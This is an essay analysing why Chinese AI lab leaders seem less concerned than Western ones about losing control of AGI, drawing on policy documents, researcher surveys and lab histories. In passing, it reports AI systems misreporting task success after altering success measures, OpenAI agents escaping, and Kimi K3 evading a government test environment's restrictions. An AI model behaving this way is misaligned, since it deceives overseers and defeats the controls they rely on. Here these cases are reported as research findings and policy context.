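China's science ministry published ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to remain under human control. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that produced them. At the time, though, regulators cared most about politically unwelcome content.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance raised the possibility that future AI could obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The regulator's September 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human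 control".

"Control" can also mean control by the Party. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers. He listed six main risks, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), he worried most that fake videos and influence campaigns could undermine social stability, and he did not mention extinction. He also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Puel argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

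A security minister would naturally worry about these things, and his essay does not invalidate the regulator's warnings. An AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power would be a problem for any government. But the two fears call for different measures, because censoring a chatbot may protect the Party but would not stop an AI agent from escaping.

On 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for AI development to slow down, and others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

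The translation of *Qiushi*'s term 智能爆发 is uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Huxiu's article on recursive self-improvement, *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), translates I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" as 智能爆炸, so *Qiushi* may not have meant Good's runaway process. But the journal's warning about goals and human survival is clear with either translation. The *Qiushi* article shows that the Party's own theorists can now discuss the danger openly, which makes fear of censorship a less convincing explanation for a lab leader's silence. It is much weaker evidence that officials would accept slower growth to reduce the risk.

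Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen three days later. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Beijing rejected the American calls to slow down and dismissed some of the warnings behind them as "fearmongering". Chinese readers could still learn what the warnings were. On 10 September, a Chinese news site carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of the report. Global Times soon attacked Anthropic's proposed remedy as a Cold War tactic.

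The Huxiu article made a more careful commercial objection, which was that safety audits are expensive, so rules requiring them could protect the companies rich enough to pay. These companies also say that stronger AI is the best defence against dangerous AI, which makes every new danger a reason to build more. The article treated the chipmaker Nvidia with equal suspicion, as its chief executive argued against the doomsday warnings while selling the hardware. The point about costs is reasonable, although a law could exempt small developers, as the California law Anthropic supported did.

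Ma Xingjun, an AI safety researcher at Fudan University, told 张静 (2026) in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* that AI was still essentially a tool and that talk of doomsday was exaggerated. But in his own experiments on self-improvement, AI sometimes reported finishing a task when it had actually changed the measure of success. He worries about the one case in ten thousand that ordinary tests miss. Looking for such cases is expensive and may never make money, but his team is doing it anyway to design safer forms of self-improvement.

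Two months before the September dispute, the newspaper Economic Observer published *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay proposing detailed limits on recursive self-improvement. It traces the idea from Good through Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and sorts self-improving systems into five levels. Ordinary programming help would need no new rules. A system that did most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits, and nobody could develop a fully self-improving one without supervision. The essay also proposed separating the stages of the work, so that no single AI could propose a change, carry it out and judge the result. This would address the cheating that Ma observed and, unlike Amodei's waiting period, would not depend on choosing the right number of days.

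In July, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), a commentary on the escape of OpenAI's agents. It explained Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people will completely lose control of AI. The commentary treated the risk as real but opposed halting development, and blamed the escape on America's market-led approach. That explanation looked incomplete in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

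### Why the worried people did not build the labs

In the West, Thiel, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave founders money when they needed it, and Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board in return. The Chinese scientists who worried about AI catastrophe had no comparable wealth, and China's AGI labs could get money from a hedge fund, an internet company's profits or the state. Even if a wealthy Chinese donor had feared AI, the labs might not have needed the money enough to accept conditions.

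A shortage of donors also limited who could work on safety. Lao Mein wrote that colleagues usually found the problem interesting and said they would consider changing jobs to work on it if a company paid well enough, but then shrugged and went back to work. OpenAI and Anthropic could hire people like that, but almost no employer in China could in early 2023. Lao Mein also thought effective altruism put people off, having heard Chinese people call it "childishly naive" for an American to go to college to change the world. Another commenter, who had Chinese friends, disagreed, having met many young people in China who were trying to do good.

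The worried scientists helped train the people who built the labs. BAAI prepared researchers for China's AI industry, and Yao's elite undergraduate programme at Tsinghua supplied people to some of the leading start-ups. But Yao's best-known warnings date from late 2023 onwards, after many of those graduates had chosen their careers. His earlier students could learn computer science from him without hearing much about the danger, whereas Legg had talked to DeepMind's job applicants about both AGI and its risks.

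Professors such as Yao and Xue could also act on their concern by advising the government, so they had less reason to start a company in order to be heard. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach China's leaders. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019 (CISS 2026). According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, unofficial talks between China and the U.S. have covered loss of control over AI.

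The main Western argument for building a dangerous technology was also less persuasive in China. Altman wanted someone other than Google to reach AGI first, and OpenAI had a plausible chance of doing so. A worried scientist who founded a lab in Beijing in 2019 or 2023 would have started behind the Americans and with fewer advanced chips, so the lab would have added to the race with little chance of winning it.

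## Do researchers who expect AGI worry more?

Most lab leaders say they expect AGI, so their views cannot show whether people who doubt it worry less. Researchers disagree much more about when AGI will arrive, and several surveys have asked them about both its timing and its dangers. The results only weakly support the idea that expecting AGI makes people fear it.

### Dates and danger since 2016

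The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" will be possible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than AGI because it includes physical work. The group then asks respondents to assume that such machines will exist and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

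*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reported the 2016 results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) compared them with the results from 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
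|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Researchers' concern did not rise when they began to expect AGI sooner. Between 2016 and 2022, their expected date for AGI hardly changed, but many more of them wanted more safety research. After ChatGPT came out, the expected date moved 13 years closer within 14 months, but support for more safety research rose by only two percentage points, and the mean estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If expecting AGI were the main source of concern, concern should have risen more after ChatGPT than before it.

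This comparison is limited because mostly different people answered each time, and group averages can hide a link between individuals' beliefs. For the question about outcomes, respondents also had to assume the machines would arrive, so their answers showed how dangerous they thought the machines would be in that case. Respondents to another question estimated, without that assumption, the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023.

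Older surveys also suggest that researchers' timelines and their estimates of risk can vary separately. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom report that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 typically saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. A 2019 survey by another team got replies from 524 of 2,652 researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they expected human-level AI by 2060, almost the same date as in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, but gave a lower median chance of an extremely bad outcome, 2%. The 2019 survey used an easier threshold for human-level AI, the ability to do almost all economically relevant tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

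All these dates are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. Three years later, Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude, though the proof may not meet the survey's definition because he was involved. Experts still disagreed widely in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts in one survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

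### Researchers from Asia

In the 2016 survey, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. The median was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Researchers' seniority and citation counts did not predict their answers.

If expecting AGI sooner makes people worry more, researchers from Asia should have been more worried than others. The 2016 paper did not give risk estimates by region, but the first version of the paper on the 2023 survey did (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). Respondents educated in Asia expected AGI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe.

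This fits the weak version of the claim, but the same respondents' answers about outcomes do not. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region, and respondents from Asia gave extremely good outcomes a higher chance than North Americans did (15% compared with 10%). Respondents from Asia seem to have been more hopeful about AI overall, and perhaps also more worried about extinction.

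The difference between 10% and 5% is also small by the standards of these surveys. AI Impacts randomly gave respondents different versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, but 10% when the question specified that people had been unable to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Since a change of wording can double the median, the regional difference is weak evidence that expecting AGI sooner makes people more afraid.

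The difference in expected dates lasted through all three surveys. It may have narrowed, from 44 years in 2016 to 11 years in 2023, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the first compares Asia with North America and the second compares Asia with all other regions combined. Wording also mattered. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but those asked about particular jobs did not expect machines to replace AI researchers for 109 years. Respondents from Asia and North America almost agreed about truck drivers, expecting machines to be able to replace them in about ten years.

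These results make it harder to argue that Chinese labs are calm because researchers from China think AGI is far away. But they are weak evidence about the staff of DeepSeek or Zhipu. The "Asia" group included India, Japan and South Korea, and many of the respondents had moved to the West. In 2023, researchers in industry were also much less likely to reply than those in universities. Zeng Yi, who prefers slower development, has led a survey in China on whether people can and should build strong AI, a term close to AGI. Neither question measures how dangerous respondents think it would be, since someone might want to build it despite expecting a 10% chance of disaster.

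### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a more revealing study in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people concerned about the dangers of AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, while the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

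In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Yet both groups thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. If such AI does arrive by then, these figures imply about a 22% chance of catastrophe for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Almost all of their disagreement was therefore about what would happen after AGI arrived.

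The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected machines to surpass humans at most mental work, but they still expected people to stay in charge for centuries.

Even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe from AI within the next 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The sceptics' median estimate for a broader set of terrible outcomes over that period, including extinction, a collapse in population and widespread misery, was 29%, compared with 40.5% for the concerned group. The two groups disagreed much more about whether AI would go badly this century than about whether it eventually would.

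Neither group moved far towards the other after weeks of discussion, so unfamiliarity with the arguments alone does not explain the sceptics' views. The sceptics are better evidence than Liang that someone can expect AGI without fearing it, because they gave numerical estimates of the risk, while Liang may have kept his worries to himself. But the study cannot show how common such sceptics are, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed about risk. It also cannot show whether expecting AGI makes people more likely to worry, because both groups expected it.

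A larger tournament the institute ran in 2022 found a similar divide between experts and forecasters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

### Knowledge of the arguments

People who expect AGI may be calm because they have never come across the arguments for fearing it. Severin Field tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

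Many experts did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the ideas were less complacent. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

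Field suggests that the scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was fairly weak, at −0.23, so one accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

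Field's survey randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts to read. Three, including an essay by Stuart Russell, warned about dangerous technology. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had caused the change. This is some evidence against the idea that experts would worry if someone explained the argument to them. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, and a short passage cannot match years of conversation with worried colleagues.

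The survey is less useful for testing whether expecting AGI leads to fear, because it asked when people wanted AGI, not when they expected it. Field did ask whether existing methods could produce AGI. Safety researchers were the most likely to think so and also by far the most worried. But there were only about ten of them, and many had probably gone into safety research because they were already worried.

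In the same survey, 42% agreed with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". These respondents clearly linked AGI's distance to a lack of worry, but the wording makes it impossible to tell whether they thought AGI was distant or simply didn't find it worrying.

### Who answers, and which belief comes first

Surveys of people who already care about AI risk produce much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a median chance of about 50% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, even before the discussion began. AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question in 2023 and got a median of 5%.

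Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered criticism of AI Impacts' links to effective altruism and its focus on extinction. Open Philanthropy, which had earlier funded OpenAI, paid for the 2023 survey. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replied that the different versions of its extinction question all produced medians of 5% or 10%. It had also offered respondents $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly worried people. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. The sample therefore probably didn't consist mostly of campaigners, although with a 15% response rate it could easily be biased in other ways.

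A small survey from February 2026 compared when 59 leading members of the risk community expected AGI with how dangerous they thought it was. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the dates accounted for about 6% of the variance in their risk estimates. The link could be stronger among researchers in general, because people who think AGI is centuries away rarely become leaders in the risk community.

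Any link between expecting AGI and worrying about it is partly arithmetic. Suppose two researchers both think AGI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe soon after it arrived. If one thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the other thinks it has a 30% chance, their estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 will be 9% and 3%. The first researcher has more reason to worry about this century, even though both consider AGI equally dangerous.

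Worry can also change a researcher's forecast. Researchers who fear AI may follow advances in AI more closely than others do, and so conclude that AGI is close. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median chance of extinction or disempowerment of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues warn that some people may think about the subject because they are already concerned. Researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly to see whether their forecasts or their fears changed first.

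## What could explain the difference

This comparison covers eleven labs. "Concern" means concern about catastrophe, and "none stated" means only that the founders expressed none in public.

| Lab | Founding background | Expectation of AGI | Concern at founding | Concern in 2026 | Costliest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Researchers who met their first big investor through the risk community | High from the start | High (Legg), milder (Hassabis) | Moderate: "cautious optimism" | Made safety conditions part of its sale to Google |
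| OpenAI | Entrepreneurs and researchers in contact with the risk community | High from the start | High | Mixed | Spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff, with money from the risk community | High from the start | High | High | Held back the first Claude in 2022 |
| Meta | Internet company | Low at first, high by 2025 | Low | High (Wang), low (Zuckerberg) | Delayed its Muse agent by several months |
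| Mistral | Former DeepMind and Meta researchers | Low | None stated | Low | None known |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | High from the start | None stated | Liang silent, company policy covers loss of control | Paid for outside tests that it could not suppress |
| Zhipu | University laboratory | Grew after founding, now high | None stated | Moderate | None confirmed, but plans large spending on interpretability |
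| Tencent | Internet company | High (its chief AI scientist) | None stated | Low | Removed hacking material from training data |
| Moonshot | Start-up led by a Tsinghua-trained researcher | AGI is its stated goal | None stated | Little stated | Removed hacking material from training data |
| MiniMax | Start-up led by a former manager at an AI company | AGI is its stated goal | None stated | Little stated | None known |
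| StepFun | Start-up led by a former Microsoft executive | AGI is its stated goal | None stated | Little stated | None known |

A founder's stated goal of building AGI may not mean much. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yan Junjie of MiniMax have said publicly that they are building AGI, according to Afra Wang's *Mandate of AI*. But in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where people make fun of the hype, and warns that "AGI" is often just a business buzzword. Her *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that other Chinese companies see MiniMax as purely commercial.

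The last column leaves out pledges, such as the voluntary safety agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made with the White House on 29 September 2026 (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

The labs whose founders worried about AI's dangers at the start all had ties to the AI risk community. Country matters less, since Meta and Mistral, both Western, started out as unconcerned as the Chinese labs. By 2026 the pattern was less clear, because some people at Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek had begun to talk about losing control of AI. At least six explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

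### Contact with the risk community

People may have learned to fear AGI from the same friends and books that taught them to take it seriously. If so, those who learned about AGI from the risk community would be worried wherever they live, and most of those who learned about it some other way would not be.

Most of the founders fit this explanation. Legg, Altman and the Amodeis knew people in the community and worried about AGI. Liang and Zuckerberg came to AGI without those contacts and seem calm about it. Brian Tse fits especially well because he worked with the community in Oxford and then started a safety consultancy in Beijing.

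There are exceptions in both directions. Mensch worked at DeepMind and Yao Shunyu at OpenAI, but neither has shown much sign of the fear. *Topology of "China AI"* describes an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies who debates on LessWrong, the community's main forum. He leads an open-source project, so reading the arguments evidently did not put him off building AI. Huang Tiejun was already asking in 2015 whether superhuman machines would be angels or devils, when he had no known connection to the Western community.

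Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offered Thompson a subtler version. He said that Americans have always understood AI in terms of AGI, so they ask whether every safety incident and every big mathematical result means AGI is close. China's political leaders look at the same events without AGI in mind. If he is right, the community passed on a way of interpreting news as well as a belief. Alexandr Wang, for example, took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence was arriving.

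People also need to trust the person who warns them, and a warning about extinction is much less persuasive when it comes with a plan to cut off their supply of chips. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) recounts explaining Amodei's views to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years, at a conference in Seoul in summer 2026. She told him that Amodei believes AI will make countries far more powerful, wants democracies to have the lead, and therefore supports export controls. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Zhang writes that many Chinese technologists now think anti-Chinese ideology is the American AI community's only motive.

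### Who chose to found labs

People worried about AGI's risks may be about equally common in China and the West but more likely to start labs in the West. Suppose that each region has 1,000 researchers who expect AGI, and that 100 of them are worried. If 5% of the worried researchers in the West found labs, compared with 1% of the others, then 5 of the 14 Western founders are worried, or 36%. If 1% of both groups in China found labs, then 1 of the 10 Chinese founders is worried, or 10%.

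This explanation requires founders to have worried about AI risk before they started their labs, as Legg, Altman and Dario Amodei did. It also requires worried people in China to have chosen other work, as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi did when they stayed in universities and advised the government. The surveys of researchers are also consistent with it, since respondents educated in Asia did not give lower estimates of the risk than those educated in the West, although many of the Asian-educated respondents were not Chinese.

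This explanation works less well for Hassabis, who wanted a tool for science and would have worked on AI anyway. It also does not explain why worried Chinese scientists did not start labs. Plausible reasons are that they lacked rich donors and had little chance of reaching AGI first, but those reasons come down to money and chips, so this explanation depends on the other explanations.

Contact with the risk community and the choice to found a lab could easily have combined to produce the difference. The community may have made more people worry about AGI, and the argument that careful people should build it first may have led some of them to found labs.

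### Distance from the frontier

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, thinks Chinese labs are calm because their models are not yet good enough to be frightening. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 about American calls for a slowdown, he replied that the American labs had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, and that they might see risks that people in China could not. He said Chinese labs might therefore have to move faster until they too could "feel the risks" (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, 2026). He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

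Huawei is China's main supplier of the hardware that trains AI models, so it would gain from a faster race. But Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet demand, so he had little need to seek more business. Qian, who has nothing to sell, partly agrees with him. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) quotes her as saying that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster. 快科技, a Chinese technology site, reported that many industry commentators also attributed the difference to the stage each country has reached.

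It is hard to say how far behind the Chinese labs are. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a collection of quotations from Liang's investor meeting that May, Liang put the lag behind America at 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally, "simply put", two years, with a twentieth of America's computing power. He hoped to reduce the lag to six months or even three.

By December a Chinese model had reached the lower figure on one measure. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. This does not contradict Liang's longer estimates, which he gave seven months earlier and about a different company, DeepSeek. Raschka's figure also leaves out any stronger models that American labs had not released,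 which was Xu's point.

If worry depended only on how good a lab's models were, Chinese leaders in December should have sounded roughly like American leaders in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown, but some did not. On 2 December Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). However, Gao does not run any of the companies in the table, and a three-month lag on a benchmark could correspond to a much longer lag in the abilities that frightened the Americans.

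The history of the Western labs is a bigger problem for Xu's explanation. Legg was worried about AI risk in 2011 and Altman in 2015, when the best AI systems were far weaker than anything DeepSeek or Zhipu has today. Distance from the frontier therefore cannot explain why the labs started out so differently. It is a better explanation for recent changes, such as Tang Jie's concern about human oversight, which he expressed once his models had begun to improve their own software.

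Xu's advice is also risky because many Chinese labs publish their models' weights. A lab that has to build a dangerous model before it can recognise the danger might find out only after thousands of people have downloaded it. ChinaTalk asked in *Kimi and Xi* whether Beijing could catch such a model before its release. DeepSeek's December policy of testing models before publishing them is meant to solve this problem, but it depends on the company's own judgement.

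### Limits on speech

Chinese lab leaders may say little in public about worries they hold privately. *Mandate of AI* reports that researchers who have publicly claimed to be working towards AGI gave visitors a much more modest answer in person: "I want AI to replace myself." Robotics founders said they wanted to solve the labour shortage. Afra Wang calls this "the wisdom of what not to say", because it is safest to describe a future that suits the state when speaking to Westerners.

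Chinese entrepreneurs have good reasons to be careful. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) recalls that Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, largely vanished from public view for five years after he criticised financial regulators. More recently, the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta. Wang argues that founders have learned to leave the largest questions, such as what AI is for, to the state. For example, when the head of the robot maker Unitree is asked why he builds humanoid robots, he always answers that it makes money.

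If caution were the main explanation, we would expect Chinese lab leaders to sound more worried in private and to avoid exactly the subjects that officials dislike. The best evidence of what they say in private is Liang's investor meeting, where he spoke freely about chips that DeepSeek was not supposed to have but did not mention danger.

The DeepSeek developer who compared Anthropic to Hitler provides a second test. Irene Zhang identifies him as Liu Shengyu and translates a passage in which he describes a future communist society of abundance. He broke off that description, worried that the rest would not get past the censors, but wrote openly about humanity's self-destruction, so he evidently thought communism was the more sensitive subject. His post was still online five days later, and a state-owned news outlet had covered it sympathetically.

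Thorbecke notes that in the third version of its AI safety framework, published in September 2026, the Chinese state also warned that AI was showing a "self-accelerating trend" and asked whether it could exceed human control. A chief executive could repeat this warning with little risk, but calling for a slowdown would be riskier.

Limits on speech probably make Chinese leaders sound calmer than they are, but probably do not explain the whole difference. Ordinary people in China also seem more optimistic. In a KPMG survey that Yaqiu Wang cites, 69% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. She warns against taking this at face value, because censorship affects both what people in China hear about AI and what they are willing to say.

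### A slower and more physical AGI

Chinese researchers may be calmer about AGI because they have a different kind of system in mind. Qian argues that many of them expect AGI to come from contact with the physical world. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described a process in which developers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images and judge what is happening around it, then give it hands and feet. The system then works in a loop, in which it predicts what will happen, acts, sees the result and uses it to change itself.

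A loop like this should be slower than one made only of software. A program can test thousands of small changes in an hour, but a robot learning to carry a glass has to make each attempt in real time. Qian thinks the idea appeals to Chinese researchers partly because they have fewer advanced chips than the Americans but a strong robotics industry. She adds that the American belief in an explosion of software suits American strengths just as well.

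This picture could make people calm, because slow progress leaves time to notice mistakes, though she does not claim that it does. But the individual cases don't fit this explanation well. Zhang Peng signed the call to ban superintelligence. Andrew Yao considers robots crucial for teaching AI about the physical world, yet he has warned that AI could eliminate us. Zhang Bo, who pioneered this kind of research in China in the 1980s, also expects people to lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Liang seems calm and believes change will be gradual, but he does not believe it must be physical. He expects useful robots to come last, after AI has learned to improve itself.

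Chinese labs' work has also become more like that of American labs. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code, about the same share that Anthropic reported in June. Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither MiniMax nor the institute used the term "recursive self-improvement". Qian does not think they were hiding anything, since automating code is useful whatever one believes about AGI. By June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) was reporting on Chinese developers' efforts to catch up in self-improving AI, and Zhipu and Tencent soon adopted the term. If Chinese researchers are calm because they expect self-improvement to be slow, their own work may soon change their minds.

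Relatedly, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. He suspects that this shapes how they think about risk, though he adds that opinion can shift quickly. If he is right, people who do expect superintelligence should be worried. But Alibaba's chief executive, Liang and Zuckerberg all expect AI to surpass people, and none of them seems frightened. The idea may describe many Chinese engineers, but it does not explain the attitudes of these well-known leaders.

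### Leaving alignment to the leaders

Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as "fast followers" who can "piggyback" on American alignment and security work. He thinks these labs take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and considers himself an outlier for thinking so.

A company short of chips might sensibly spend them on catching up and wait for other labs to develop safety methods. OpenAI and DeepMind published the method of training AI on human judgements, and labs everywhere now use it. Amodei has said he hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's safety methods.

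But a follower relying on the leaders should have been alarmed in September 2026, when the leaders said they needed more time. Xu instead recommended going faster, and state media called the warnings a tactic. Zhipu also plans to spend heavily on its own interpretability research, which would be odd if it expected the Americans to do that work.

The borrowed safety methods may also be a poor fit for Chinese labs. A Chinese company that publishes its weights needs safeguards that still work after others retrain the model, and American rivals with closed models have less reason to develop them. If Chorzempa is right, Chinese labs are relying on others to solve a safety problem that is partly specific to Chinese labs.

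Chorzempa's account also explains a lack of effort on alignment better than a lack of fear. A fast follower that relies on other companies to solve alignment must believe that it matters. Liang never mentioned alignment to his investors and gave no sign of relying on anyone else to solve it.

### How much founding background could explain

A simple calculation shows how a large difference in concern could appear without any difference in belief. The numbers are invented. Suppose that every founder in both the West and China expects AGI. Among founders from the risk community 90% are worried, and among all other founders 20% are. If r is the share of a country's founders who come from the community, then the share who are worried is:

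0.9r + 0.2(1 − r)

If 60% of Western founders and only 5% of Chinese founders come from the community, then 62% of Western founders and 23.5% of Chinese founders are worried, a gap of 38.5 percentage points. This gap appears even though everyone expects AGI and founders with the same background are equally likely to worry in both places. Someone who compared only the overall percentages might wrongly attribute the gap to Chinese culture or politics.

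The result depends heavily on how strongly the community is linked to worry. If 40% of its founders were worried instead of 90%, the shares would be 32% in the West and 21% in China, a gap of 11 points. The calculation is the same whether the community made its members worry or attracted people who were already worried.

The gap would look wider than it is if worried founders in China were less likely to speak up than those in the West. If half of the worried Chinese founders kept quiet and all the worried Western ones spoke up, an observer would count about 12% of founders as worried in China and still 62% in the West.

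The small number of labs is another reason for caution. None of the six Chinese labs in the table had a founder who stated a concern about catastrophe at the start. If each lab had one main founder with a 23.5% chance of being worried, the chance that none of the six would be worried is 0.765^6, or about 20%. So even if founders say exactly what they think, this result is quite compatible with nearly a quarter of people like them being worried.

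### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The best way to separate the risk community's influence on researchers from worried people's choice of lab would be to survey researchers before they join a lab and again a few years later. If the community spreads the fear, researchers should become more worried after joining labs with close ties to it. If worried people simply choose those labs, they should already be worried when they join and change little afterward.

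New translation projects make a similar test possible in China. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) mentions several recent efforts to bring writing on AI safety to Chinese readers, and warns that cynicism and nationalism may get in the way. Researchers could give this material to a randomly chosen subset of engineers, then ask all the engineers some months later when they expect AGI and how dangerous they think it is. If the readers became more worried without changing their minds about when AGI will arrive, then the arguments affect concern separately from that expectation.

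To test Xu's idea, researchers could ask Chinese-born staff at American labs, who work with some of the strongest models, how much they worry about AI. If being close to those models produces the fear, these staff should worry about as much as their colleagues and more than similar people in Beijing. Liang told his investors that there was almost no gap in talent between the two countries because the researchers were "the same group of people". If he is right, few other differences between the groups would affect the comparison. It would also be strong evidence against Xu's idea if a Chinese lab took the lead and its staff stayed calm.

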